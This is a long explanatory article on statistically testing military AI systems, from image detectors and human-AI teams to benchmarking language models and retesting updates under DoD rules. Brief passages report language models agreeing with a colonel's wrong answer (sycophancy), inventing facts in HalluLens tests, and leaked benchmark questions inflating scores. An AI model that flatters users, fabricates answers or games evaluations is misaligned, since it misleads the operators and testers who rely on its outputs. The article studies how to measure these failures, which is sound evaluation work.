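Separate counts also let a commander recalculate the figure for a new place without another test, provided that haze there resembles the haze on the range. The profile is often the least certain part of the calculation, because planners may know the local weather well but have to guess how often an enemy will use smoke or netting. If the enemy waits for haze, the relevant failure rate is close to 10%, regardless of how often haze occurs. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) studies the data behind such estimates.

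### Thirty frames of the same truck

Video makes it easy to collect a large number of test cases. Suppose an aircraft films 100 vehicles and testers take 30 frames of each, for a total of 3,000. If the detector misses a truck in one frame because a tree covers half of it, the detector will probably miss it in the next frame too.

Statisticians describe this with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if frames of the same vehicle are no more alike than any others and 1 if they always give the same result. Let each frame's result have variance σ². The sum over m frames of one vehicle has a variance of mσ² from the frames themselves, plus m(m − 1)ρσ² from the pairs that vary together. Dividing by the variance for m independent frames, mσ², gives the factor by which correlation inflates the total:

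inflation = 1 + (m − 1)ρ = 1 + 29 × 0.5 = 15.5

effective number of frames = 3,000 / 15.5 ≈ 194

At an accuracy of 90%, the 95% range widens from about 1.1 percentage points either side to about 4.2. Filming at ten times the frame rate would add 27,000 images but raise the effective number only from 194 to about 199, whereas filming another 100 vehicles would double it.

Correlation is especially misleading with the zero-failure rule. The aircraft filmed only 100 vehicles in 3,000 frames, and the system missed none. Counting every frame as a trial appears to demonstrate a reliability of 0.999, which needs 2,995 trials. If testers instead count each vehicle as one trial, the 100 successes demonstrate about 0.97 per vehicle. Even that may be too high if all 100 were on the same road on the same morning.

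Testers can estimate ρ by comparing how much results vary between vehicles with how much they vary between frames of one vehicle, but some doubt about independence will remain. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) uses conservative Bayesian inference and reports that, when assessors have some doubt about independence, a long enough run without failures lowers their confidence. Such a run could come from a reliable system or from a test that keeps repeating itself. An occasional failure can help, probably because it shows that the trials are not all copies of one another.

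### A reliability estimate built from small regions

Test counts also miss some failures, because a test set contains only one version of each image and a tiny change can flip a model's output. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) proposed a method that combines the operational profile with tests of slightly altered versions of each image. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the British defence ministry's research arm, funded the work with other public bodies and employs two of the authors. The paper carries a notice that it doesn't represent ministry policy.

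The method estimates the probability that the model will misclassify the next random input. It has four steps.

| Step | What the assessors do | What they have to assume |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Divide | Split all possible inputs into small cells | Each cell has one right answer, and existing data show how small the cells must be |
| Weight | Estimate how often real inputs will fall in each cell | The data represent actual use |
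| Test | Feed the model random inputs from a cell and count the errors | Inputs spread evenly within a cell; the model beats random guessing in every cell |
| Combine | Multiply each cell's error rate by its weight and add the results | The estimates for different cells are independent |

For the "Weight" step, the team used kernel density estimation, which places a small hump over each data point and adds the humps to make a smooth map of where inputs are common. The final sum has the same form as the haze calculation, but with thousands of cells instead of two kinds of weather.

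In the simplest demonstration, each input was a point in a square and the model had to give its colour. The smallest distance between points of different colours was just over 0.004, so the team divided the square into 62,500 cells, each 0.004 wide. The method estimated a misclassification probability of 0.49%, whereas the model's error on ordinary test data was 1.8%. On another, sparser dataset, the estimate was 0.83% and the test error was 8.0%.

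The tenfold gap between the method's estimate and the ordinary test error ought to worry a buyer, because both estimate the same quantity if the data represent actual use, as the method assumes. Dong and colleagues take the low error rates within cells as a sign that the models were robust. Small test sets might explain some of the gap. Another likely cause is the treatment of cells that contain no labelled data, where the assessors accept the model's most frequent answer as correct. If the model is consistently wrong in such a cell, the method treats it as almost perfect there. Dong and colleagues concede that this is a strong assumption where a model has regions of very bad performance, as a detector that misses every truck under snow does.

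The published upper bounds also look too tight. For the first demonstration, the paper gives a variance of 0.000004 and a 97.5% upper bound of 0.4899%, barely above the estimate. With that variance, the paper's formula gives a bound of about 0.88%. The formula gives the published bound only if 0.000004 is the standard deviation.

Photographs need further approximations. A colour image 256 pixels square contains 196,608 numbers, too many to divide the space of possible images into cells. The team therefore trained a network to compress each image to eight numbers, mapped the operational profile in that smaller space, and tested a random sample of cells around existing images. This adds a seventh assumption to the six in the table, that the sampling accounts for most of the uncertainty.

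The team tested this version on a simulated underwater vehicle that had to recognise six objects, including a pipe, an oil barrel and its docking cage, and on a real wheeled robot that recognised five traffic signs. For the underwater vehicle, adversarial training, in which developers train a model on images altered to fool it, improved the estimated reliability. For the robot, it cut average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81, and the team warns that such a large loss can outweigh the gain in robustness. The method adds information because an ordinary accuracy test would have shown the loss but not the gain. The estimates settled as the team sampled more cells, which shows that the calculation converges, but only a count of failures in later use could show that the figure is right.

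Dong and colleagues doubt that any equally rigorous method for machine learning relies on weaker assumptions than this one. At present, though, the method is probably more useful for comparing two versions of a model than for showing a commander how often either will fail.

### From the model to the mission

A wrong classification causes harm only through its effect on the rest of the system. In one sequence that Dong and colleagues traced for the underwater vehicle, the model misidentifies an object, the route planner receives the wrong information, and the vehicle comes too close to the equipment it is inspecting. They found such sequences by asking, for each flow of data, what would happen if the data arrived too late, had the wrong value or didn't arrive.

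They then arranged the results in a fault tree, a diagram that works down from a harmful event to its possible causes. If any one of several rare causes is enough to produce the harm, their probabilities roughly add. If the harm requires all of them together, the probabilities multiply, provided the causes are independent. Engineers can also start with a tolerable rate of harm and calculate how reliable the classifier has to be. This calculation gives a reason to require 0.99 or 0.999, which a test of the model alone can't provide.

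The US Department of Defense has organised its advice similarly. CDAO (2024) announced a four-part set of test frameworks in May 2024. The table paraphrases the definitions in CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024), and the last column applies them to the vehicle detector.

| Part | What testers evaluate | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI model | The model and its data, given the needs of the system and mission | Does it find trucks in haze? |
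| Systems integration | How reliably, compatibly and securely the model works inside the system | Do its detections reach the operator's screen in time? |
| Human systems integration | Whether it helps people understand the situation, decide and carry out their mission | Do operators reject its false alarms? |
| Operational | The whole capability on representative missions against realistic adversaries | Does the unit find and hit the right targets? |

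CDAO presents the model, systems and human frameworks on its resource page as guides to "what to consider" in a test strategy. It is tempting to take a number from each part and multiply. Suppose the detector finds 95% of targets, operators confirm 90% of correct detections, and the weapon works 98% of the time:

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.98 ≈ 0.84

Together, three components that perform well individually produce a system that fails about one time in six. Multiplying their success rates is correct only if the second figure is the operators' success rate on targets that the detector found, and the third is the weapon's success rate on targets that the operators confirmed. Teams that test components separately usually don't measure these rates. For example, the operators may have worked from sharp photographs that the testers chose, without the detector.

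### When components fail for the same reason

Haze makes the detector's task harder, and the operator looks at the same hazy picture. Suppose 20% of missions take place in haze and the component averages stay the same.

| | Clear air | Haze | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detection | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Operator confirmation | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.90 |
| Weapon function | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
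| All three | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.85 |

The true average chance of success is 0.85, slightly higher than the 0.84 from multiplying the averages, because the failures fall on the same missions and more of the other missions have none. In haze, however, a crew's chance of success is below one half. If haze rises to 60% of missions, the average drops to 0.65.

Shared causes do much more damage where one component is supposed to catch another's mistakes. Suppose the detector marks 5% of civilian trucks as military, and operators wrongly confirm 10% of such marks. Multiplying gives a 0.5% chance that both will get a civilian truck wrong. Now suppose the detector's error rate is 1% in clear air and 21% in haze, and the operators' rate is 2% and 42%. With haze in 20% of cases, the averages are still 5% and 10%, but the chance of a joint error is

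0.8 × 0.01 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.21 × 0.42 ≈ 1.8%

This is more than three times the first answer, and Knight and Leveson's programs failed together for much the same reason. Haze is an easy case because testers can see it and report results in haze separately. Operators may share the detector's errors in ways that nobody records. For example, an operator who has watched the detector be right all morning may confirm the next detection less carefully. Testers therefore have to measure how operators perform with the detector's real output, including its mistakes.

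In principle, testers could avoid the multiplication by counting successes over complete missions. To show at 95% confidence that at least 80% of missions succeed, the zero-failure rule requires 14 trials. But a system with a true success rate of 84% has about a 9% chance of succeeding 14 times in a row. A fairer test, which gave that system an 80% chance of passing, would take nearly 600 missions, more than most programmes could afford with live weapons.

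Testers can still check the multiplied figure with a smaller number of complete missions. If the component success rates multiply to 84%, about 25 of 30 live missions should succeed. If only 18 do, bad luck is a very unlikely explanation, and the testers should review the 12 failures for something the separate tests left out, such as a delay between the detector and the screen, or smoke that blinded both the camera and the weapon's seeker.

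## Benchmarks for comparison with people and for language models

Whether a mission success rate of 84% with the detector would be an improvement depends on whether the unit managed, say, 70% or 90% without it. The Defense Innovation Board asked for such comparisons in 2019, using the phrase "relative to human performance". Users will probably make them even if testers don't. The National Academies, writing about AI testing for the Air Force, expected that operators would always judge an AI-enabled system against its performance before AI was added.

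### What a fair comparison needs

An analyst rarely works from a single image tile. She knows where the aircraft was flying, can look at yesterday's picture of the same road, and can ask a colleague. If testers give her only the tiles that the detector gets, both have the same inputs, but the task is unfamiliar to her and she may do it badly. If they give her everything she normally uses, they are comparing two ways of working, and she has more information than the detector. Either comparison can be useful, as long as testers report which one they ran. Testers need to take the same care with time limits, since an analyst who gets two seconds per tile will miss vehicles she would find in thirty.

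Testers also need enough analysts. Suppose five trained analysts average 85%, with a standard deviation of 8 points between their scores. The 95% confidence interval for the average is then about 10 points either side, so a detector that scores 90% has not clearly beaten them. With 20 analysts, the interval narrows to about 4 points either side. Giving the same five people more tiles would help very little, as with filming the same truck for longer. The analysts should also be people who do this job, because students are easier to recruit but also easier for a detector to beat.

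The comparison also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. The hypothetical detector missed 20 of 100 vehicles in 1,000 tiles and raised 40 false alarms. If the average analyst missed 30 vehicles but raised only 5 false alarms on the same tiles, the detector would be better only if finding 10 more vehicles outweighed raising 35 more false alarms.

| | Accuracy | Cost if a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm | Cost if a false alarm is 5 times as bad as a miss |
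| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detector | 94% | 20 × 10 + 40 = 240 | 20 + 40 × 5 = 220 |
| Average analyst | 96.5% | 30 × 10 + 5 = 305 | 30 + 5 × 5 = 55 |

The analyst is more accurate, but the detector is better for a commander who is searching for missile launchers and can check every detection. The detector becomes the better choice when a miss is more than 3.5 times as bad as a false alarm.

DARPA's simulated dogfights of August 2020 show how much the conditions of a comparison matter. A program from Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five of their fights. The program received exact data on the other aircraft's position, which the pilot had to judge by eye through a virtual-reality headset. It also relied on head-on gun attacks, which Air Force training rules forbid. Even ignoring these differences, the zero-failure rule supports only the conclusion, with 95% confidence,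 that the program would win at least 55% of its fights with that pilot. Because the program fought only one pilot, the result is almost no evidence of how it would do against others.

### Which people to compare with

The average operator is an obvious threshold but often the wrong one. Many units don't rely on one person's judgement. If three analysts are each right 85% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 94% of the time:

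0.85³ + 3 × 0.85² × 0.15 ≈ 0.94

A detector that scores 90% does better than the average analyst but worse than the panel. The panel's true advantage is smaller because real analysts find some of the same images difficult, but a panel can still do better than a detector that outperforms the average analyst. A unit that already has a second analyst check every strike should compare the detector with both analysts working together.

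Twenty analysts who each miss 15% of vehicles will miss partly different ones, whereas twenty drones that carry the same model will miss the same ones under the same conditions. Camouflage that works against one drone will also work against the others. A force that relies on the model can therefore be worse off than one that relies on analysts, even if the model matches the average analyst's error rate.

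In other cases the threshold is too high. If an air force collects far more images than its analysts can open, most of them would realistically go unexamined without a detector. A detector that finds 60% of the vehicles in those images is worth having, even though any trained analyst would do better.

### Adding a person to the model

Comparing the model with a person helps a commander decide whether to replace the person. Armed forces more often want to know whether to give the model to the person, and for that testers have to compare people who have the model with people who work alone. The result doesn't follow from the two separate scores. Let p be the share of the model's outputs that are right, w the share of those right outputs that the analyst wrongly overturns, and c the share of wrong outputs that the analyst corrects:

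team accuracy = p(1 − w) + (1 − p)c

If a model is right 90% of the time, and an analyst corrects 60% of its mistakes but overturns 5% of its right answers, the team is right 91.5% of the time. If the analyst overturns 15% of the right answers, the team's accuracy falls to 82.5%, which is worse than the model alone and worse than an analyst who scores 85% without it. The team beats the model only if the share of mistakes the analyst corrects is more than p / (1 − p) times the share of right answers the analyst overturns, where p is the model's accuracy. That threshold rises from 9 times for a model that is 90% accurate to 99 times for one that is 99% accurate.

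Overriding too often is a problem among military users. DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme, which included the 2020 dogfights, later had expert test pilots supervise an autonomous system. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, the pilots often overrode the system too early because they distrusted its unfamiliar tactics. Such distrust raises w in the formula. Kane and Chaudhry worry about the opposite error with language models, whose articulate recommendations and precise coordinates may lead operators to defer to them, which would lower c.

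Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone of MIT pooled 106 experiments on human-AI teams in 2024. On average, the teams did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two partners alone. Combining the two tended to help where people were stronger and hurt where the AI was stronger, much as the formula predicts. Few of the tasks resembled military ones, and most of the people were not trained operators who had worked with the system for months. Still, a programme that compared teams only with people alone would have reported success in many cases where the model alone did better.

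To run such a test, a team could divide 400 images into two matched sets. Half of the analysts work on the first set with the detector and on the second without it, and the other half do the reverse. The team can then compare each analyst's results with and without the detector, and nobody sees an image twice. The analysts need practice with the detector first, because otherwise the test measures their unfamiliarity with it.

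The Department of Defense requires operational testers to evaluate human-machine integration. The measures include how often the system does its assigned tasks correctly, how often it does unintended ones, and how quickly it responds. None of these requires a comparison group of people working without the machine. The evaluation system that the Defense Innovation Unit sought in March 2026 would include such a group. Peck reports that it would also let experts assess workload and usability, and would simulate stress and failing networks under repeatable conditions.

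### Language models remain outside the manual

All of this assumes that testers can tell a right output from a wrong one. A language model may be used for tasks such as drafting logistics plans and summarising intelligence reports, for which there may be no single right output. Reinforcement learning poses a related difficulty, because a reward at the end of a long sequence of choices gives testers no correct answer for each step. The 2024 manual excludes both until test procedures mature, and the Department of Defense left generative AI and a fuller treatment of reinforcement learning to later editions of its developmental guidebook.

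Neither document appears to have changed since. In July 2026, the *DoDI 5000.98 and DoDM Information* page of DOT&E, the operational test office, still presented the 2024 manuals. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*, whose latest entry is from April 2026, shows no second edition of the guidebook. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation* page of the Office of the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering listed no news in April either. In its *2025 Annual Report*, DOT&E undertook to re-examine and overhaul test policy, guidance and manuals, so a revision may be coming. It could add procedures for language models or remove existing requirements.

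The exclusion exempts language models only from the AI-specific rules, such as the requirement for an independent test set. DoDI 5000.98, the general instruction on operational and live-fire testing, still covers every system that the Department buys through its standard acquisition process.

Meanwhile, use has grown very quickly. The Pentagon's generative AI hub opened in December 2025 and has since recorded almost 1.7 million users (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). Kane and Chaudhry report that Claude helped generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury.

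### The case for continuous benchmarking

A policy fellow at the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, argues in a memo for the group that the Department lacks standard, enforceable safety benchmarks for AI, especially for open-ended or adaptive uses, and relies on scattered, often vendor-led pilots. Buyers therefore risk acquiring models that underperform or behave erratically under pressure. *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, makes a similar argument and compares fielding an untested model to fielding a fighter jet that has had no flight tests.

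Under the Federation's plan, vendors would have to run their models on the Department's benchmarks before they could win a contract. The tests would run through Tradewinds, an existing platform for buying AI quickly. Officials would store the tasks, metrics and results in a central repository to compare models and follow each one over time. A Department team would attack the models before deployment, using classified knowledge of real threats. Testing would continue after deployment to catch declining performance. Separate benchmarks would cover particular regions and missions, and teams of people and AI as well as models alone.

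The CDAO would lead the work with the Defense Innovation Unit and a White House council of chief AI officers from across the government. The CDAO has since become the Super Intelligence Office, though its existing programmes continue, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. The Federation asks for $10 million, possibly from $500 million set aside for AI at the combatant commands, on top of an existing $10 million test and research budget.

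That sum looks small, because benchmarking an advanced model can cost millions of dollars, according to the memo. Kane and Chaudhry report that the Department expanded its list of frontier AI vendors on its most highly classified networks from one to eight in May 2026. At $2 million a model, testing one model from each vendor would cost $16 million, not counting retests after updates. Many benchmarks cost much less to run, but not those that need trained officers and a simulated headquarters.

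The choice of testers is a more serious weakness. The Federation would give the adversarial testing to the CDAO's AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, partly because the cell has experience scaling AI quickly. Staff whose job is to get models into use quickly have a reason not to find faults that would delay deployment. The operational test agencies, which were set up to be independent of the people buying the system, have no stated role in the plan.

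The plan also mentions standard safety thresholds for purchasing but proposes no numbers, and it leaves the interval between tests for further study because experts have not agreed on one. It gives no example of a benchmark score at the time of purchase predicting how well a model later worked for a military unit. A short memo could hardly settle all of this, but without thresholds, a mandatory benchmark would only require vendors to submit a score.

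### Pilots and early benchmarks

The Department had already tried some of these ideas in a pilot that the CDAO and the company Scale AI began in February 2024 to develop a framework for evaluating AI models for defence. The Federation of American Scientists considers the pilot a promising start but wants the Department to take over the lead from vendors. Scale AI has also worked with the Department, Anduril and Microsoft on AI products for the Indo-Pacific and European commands, so it is helping to design tests that might be used to evaluate its own products.

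For its other pilot, the CDAO worked with the non-profit Humane Intelligence and asked clinicians and healthcare analysts to look for faults in chatbots for military medicine. Fox reports in *DoD to develop scalable genAI testing datasets* that more than 200 people compared three language models and produced over 800 findings of possible vulnerabilities and biases, or about four per participant. These findings can help developers decide what to fix and can become questions in a later benchmark. They don't give a failure rate, because the number of faults found depends on how hard people looked. For example, 800 findings would be one for every ten prompts if participants sent 8,000 prompts, but one for every hundred if they sent 80,000.

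The *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues at CSIS, 2025) is one of the few published benchmarks close to military decisions, and its questions have no right answers. It was used to test seven language models on 400 foreign-policy scenarios covering escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. Some models, including Qwen2 72B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, recommended escalation significantly more often than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. All of these models are now old, and a tendency to escalate could be a fault or sound advice depending on the crisis. A staff officer would nevertheless want to know that two products differ in how often they recommend escalation before asking either of them for options.

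The Defense Innovation Unit sought its evaluation system as part of Mystic Depot, a programme it launched with the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing* (2026). An evaluation harness is software that sends tasks to any model, collects its answers and scores them the same way each time. *Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Test Harness* (Freeman, Adams and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier work on one, which the operational test office sponsored. Mystic Depot also covers benchmarks. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek AI Evaluation Harness, Benchmark Proposals*, vendors must show how they would write benchmarks for unclassified, secret and top-secret work. The benchmarks must resist gaming, adapt as models change, and separate good models from mediocre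 ones. Vendors must also set baselines with openly available models. Using these models is cheaper than recruiting officers to set a baseline, and anyone can rerun them later, but a product could beat that baseline and still perform worse than the staff it is meant to help.

Somebody also has to grade the answers. If two officers each pass 80% of a model's summaries, they will agree on 68% of them by chance alone (0.8² + 0.2²). Statisticians correct for this with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. If the officers in fact agree on 85%:

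kappa = (0.85 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.53

That is only moderate agreement, so some of the difference between two models' scores may come from which officer graded which summary. Both officers should therefore grade a shared sample and settle their disagreements in writing before the main test.

### Leaked questions and full marks

Developers train language models on huge amounts of text from the internet, so a published benchmark may end up in the training data, questions, answers and all. Take a model that would get 60% of new questions right. If 30% of the benchmark has leaked and the model has memorised those answers, its score is

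0.3 × 100% + 0.7 × 60% = 72%

A language model that saw some of the test questions in training can outscore a model that saw none of them and answers 70% correctly. Near-duplicate images in a detector's training and test sets cause the same problem, but people outside the company that built a language model usually can't inspect its training data to find the overlap.

Defenders of benchmarks reply that testers can keep the questions private. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency, will grade models for civilian use on exclusive data in its AI Technology Evaluation. Classified questions are unlikely to appear on the internet, but a vendor that runs the model on its own servers receives the questions in every test. The Department therefore needs to run the model on computers it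 controls or replace the questions regularly. Outside experts also can't point out wrong answers in a private benchmark's answer key, because they can't see it.

Saturation, in which every leading model scores close to full marks, is harder to prevent. The Federation of American Scientists suggests a military version of MMLU, a general-knowledge test with four-choice questions on 57 subjects, but the best models were already scoring close to 90% on MMLU in 2024. Small differences between scores near 100% mean very little. If two models score 97% and 98% on separate samples of 500 questions, the 95% confidence interval for the 1-point gap is about ±1.9 points, so the higher-scoring model may well be no better. A few mistakes in the answer key can also account for most of the remaining errors.

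The Department's 2026 AI strategy makes this worse, because it calls for new frontier models to be in use within 30 days of release. A benchmark that takes a year to write could be too easy by the time it is finished. Testers can write tasks of widely varying difficulty, including some that no current model can do, and add harder ones as scores rise. An easy test can still serve as a minimum standard. If every good model gets 98% on questions about basic medical dosages, a product that gets 85% should not be used in a field hospital.

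### How wording changes the score

Language models can answer the same question differently when its wording changes. Testers who put 200 questions to a model in five wordings might get scores of 84, 81, 79, 76 and 70%. The average is 78%, but a vendor could choose the best wording and report 84%. A soldier in a hurry will not use the vendor's wording, so the average and the lowest score are both more informative than the highest.

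Some changes in wording are worth testing separately. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user. Testers can measure it by asking a question neutrally, then asking it again with a remark that the colonel favours a particular wrong answer, and counting how many right answers change. Another known weakness is the reversal curse, in which a model that has learned a fact in one direction can't use it in the other. It may name the brigade that an officer commands but fail to name the officer when asked who commands the brigade. Testers can find such failures by asking about each fact in both directions.

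*NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations* (Jamison, 2026) explains that NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy, on a fixed set of questions, from generalised accuracy, on the wider population of similar questions. If a model answers 100 questions ten times each and gets the same 80 right every time, its benchmark accuracy is exactly 80%, with no uncertainty. But those 100 questions are a small sample of what soldiers might ask, so its generalised accuracy could easily be 8 points higher or lower. Treating all 1,000 answers as independent would give a margin of 2.5 points either side, which is too wide for benchmark accuracy and too narrow for generalised accuracy.

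The agency recommends considering generalised linear mixed models for this. In a simple version, the chance p that model i answers question j correctly depends on the model's ability and the question's difficulty:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = abilityᵢ − difficultyⱼ

The analyst treats the questions' difficulties as random draws from a larger population and estimates how much they vary. This gives a range for generalised accuracy and shows which questions are hard for every language model, perhaps because the answer key is wrong. The method works well only if the chosen statistical model fits the data. It also can't make the sample representative. If all 100 questions come from field manuals, the estimate applies only to questions about field manuals.

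### Whether scores predict performance on a mission

Reliability varies so much by task that a high score on one task is weak evidence of reliability on another. Kane and Chaudhry cite HalluLens, a 2025 benchmark for false statements, on which frontier models made things up in roughly 27 to 85% of short factual queries. When asked about something that doesn't exist, they invented an answer up to 94% of the time. These rates are alarming for a system that helps to choose targets, but they don't measure that system's error rate. Newer models may do better, and so may a military system that looks facts up in a database, because HalluLens makes models rely on memory. The system could also do worse if its database is out of date.

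To find out whether a benchmark predicts mission success, researchers would have to score several models on it, have units use each model on comparable missions, and see whether the rankings agree. With only eight vendors, each supplying one model, even a correlation of 0.7 between score and mission success would not quite be distinguishable from chance at the usual 5% level. Differences between missions would add noise, and vendors would probably have replaced all eight models before the study ended.

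The pace of work also matters. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. An experienced officer who takes ten minutes over each of the model's suggestions in a benchmark would catch many more mistakes than the same officer could in 86 seconds. More officers could share the queue, so the right test depends on how many people the unit has. Testers would also need to record how the correction rate changes as the time per target shrinks.

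Supporters of benchmarking can accept most of these criticisms and still want the tests, because a low score can rule a product out even if a high one doesn't guarantee success. A model that can't read a map grid, for example, will not plan a convoy well. The Federation of American Scientists also wants benchmarks for particular uses, with measures such as correct identification in satellite images, delay in fast decisions and compliance with rules of engagement. These are closer to the mission than general-knowledge tests, but somebody still has to check whether they predict performance in the field. Starting with military exercises would take fairly little extra work, since staff already spend days planning against a simulated enemy. A second cell could do the same planning with a language model, and umpires could score both plans without knowing which is which.

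## Retesting a model after a deliberate update

A score from such an exercise applies only to the model version tested, and the vendor may replace that version within weeks. Developers update image detectors too, because they have collected new images, the aircraft has a new camera, or the model must fit on a smaller computer. After each update, testers must decide how much of the old evidence still applies.

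| Change | What could go wrong | Sensible minimum retest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retraining on new images | The model improves on the new images but gets worse on some old ones | All earlier test cases, plus hidden cases like the new images |
| New camera | Colour, sharpness or noise differs from the training images | Test images from that camera, and some live flights |
| Compressed model | A few outputs change, sometimes for rare kinds of vehicle | Both versions on the same images, using the drone's own computer |
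| Supplier's new version | Almost anything, if the supplier doesn't explain what it changed | The buyer's whole set of benchmark tasks |

### From proposal to release

The procedure for a deliberate update comes partly from DoD Manual 5000.101 and partly from ordinary software practice. The programme first records what it is changing. If engineers retrain the detector and also lower its threshold, but record only the retraining, testers may attribute detections to the new training images when the lower threshold produced them. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, a Department instruction that took effect on September 8, 2026 requires a similar record of the AI models, versions and significant datasets that teams use to write or test software. The instruction covers AI used as a programming tool, not the models inside fielded systems.

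Someone has to judge the risk of an update. They can do this better by considering what harm a wrong output could do, and how often the old and new versions disagree on the same images, than by measuring how much code changed. Engineers can replace all of a model's parameters without changing any code.

Testers then run regression tests, which repeat earlier tests to check that what worked before still works. If the change meets a trigger the programme set in advance, such as a new sensor or a new type of target, testers also repeat some or all of the operational tests.

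A version that passes goes to a few units first. They can begin by running the new model alongside the old one while showing analysts only the old model's detections. When two yes-or-no outputs differ, exactly one is right, so testers need to label only the disagreements to find out which model is better. If the models differ on 5.4% of 10,000 new tiles, a person has to check 540 tiles. This comparison won't reveal vehicles that both models miss. Once the units rely on the new version, 100 patrols without a serious miss rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 3%.

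The programme also keeps the old version ready, along with its threshold, its software libraries and any hardware it needs. Going back to the old version is easy after retraining, but may be impossible after a change of camera if the old model works badly with the new camera and mechanics have removed the old ones. Going back also restores the old model's weaknesses, which an enemy may have learned to exploit.

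### A better score with new failures

Suppose testers run both versions of the detector on the same 1,000 cases. The old model makes 50 errors and the new one makes 44.

| | New model right | New model wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old model right | 926 | 24 |
| Old model wrong | 30 | 20 |

Accuracy rises from 95.0% to 95.6%, but the new model has fixed 30 errors and introduced 24. Statisticians use McNemar's test to judge whether such a difference could easily be luck. The test ignores the 946 cases on which both models are right or both are wrong, because those cases can't show which model is better. If the models were equally good, each of the other 54 cases would be as likely to favour one as the other. With b fixes and c new failures:

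McNemar's statistic = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (30 − 24)² / (30 + 24) = 36 / 54 ≈ 0.67

The gain is not significant at the usual 5% level because the statistic is below 3.84. Two equally good models would differ by at least this much about 41% of the time. The 95% range for the change in accuracy is from a loss of 0.8 points to a gain of 2.0. If fixes and new failures stayed in the same proportions, testers would need about 5,800 cases for the gain to be significant.

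If the new model had fixed 6 errors and introduced none, the totals would still be 50 and 44. An exact calculation, which suits small counts better, gives a probability of about 3%, so that result would be significant. Testers should therefore report fixes and new failures separately.

New failures can do disproportionate harm because analysts learn where a detector goes wrong. An analyst who knows that the old model misses netted trucks will search netting by eye and trust the model elsewhere. If the new model finds netted trucks but misses some at dusk, she will check the wrong images. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues showed in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019) that a more accurate update can make a person and a model perform worse together. They proposed measuring the share of cases the old model got right that the new model also gets right, which here is 926 / 950, or 97.5%. They also proposed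 penalising new errors during training, which may reduce accuracy somewhat.

### Which of the 24 would block a release

A programme can sort the 24 new failures by the harm they would cause. It could instead reject any update that fails a case the old model got right, but few retrained models would pass.

| New failure | Cases | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Truck mostly cut off by the edge of the tile | 9 | Accept, because the next tile shows the whole truck |
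| False alarm on a farm building | 8 | Accept, if analysts have time for the extra checks |
| Wrong label in the test set | 3 | Correct the label and score both models again |
| Missed missile launcher under netting | 4 | Block the release |

Correcting the three labels turns three new failures into fixes. The counts become 33 fixes and 21 new failures, and the statistic rises to 2.67, which is still not significant. However, testers who check labels only where the new model did worse will bias the comparison in its favour, so they should also check the original 30 fixes.

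If the new model missed four netted launchers that the old one found, and found none that the old one missed, those four launchers would block the release. They are too few to prove that the new model is worse at finding launchers, because two equally good models that disagreed on four launchers would split this unevenly 12.5% of the time. But a commander searching for launchers shouldn't have to wait for statistical significance before rejecting the update. Units can keep the old version while testers photograph more launchers under netting.

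The programme should list its blocking failures before it sees the results, because staff facing a close deadline can find a reason to excuse almost any of the 24 failures. If the developer receives the four launcher images, testers will need other hidden images for the retest.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

DoD Directive 3000.09 covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons and excludes unarmed platforms, so it would apply to the detector only as part of a weapon system. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) replaced the original directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012). Both versions have rules for changes made after a weapon's initial operational test.

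| | 2012 text | 2023 text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changes that need testing | "Any further changes" | "Any further changes", as the operational test director directs |
| Software test | A regression test "shall be applied" | "Best-available DoD means and methods" |
| Purpose of the test | To check that critical safety features have not got worse | The same |
| New or revised operating state | "Shall undergo integrated T&E" | "Appropriate and tailored additional T&E", as the director directs |
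| Changed transitions between states | May require a new operational test of the whole system | The same |
| Monitoring for changes that need more tests | Not mentioned | The service that owns the weapon must provide for it |

An operating state is the system's status at a given moment. An armed drone might have four states: searching, tracking, attacking and returning. The state transition matrix shows which states can follow each one. If an update allowed the drone to go directly from searching to attacking, testers might have to repeat the operational test of the whole system.

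These terms suit rule-based software better than trained models. Retraining the drone's detector adds no new state or transition, but the drone may start tracking objects it used to ignore. The 2012 text covered this case by requiring a regression test after any change. The 2023 text still requires software tests but no longer uses the term "regression test". It also leaves more to the operational test director, whose office has since lost most of its authorised civilian posts.

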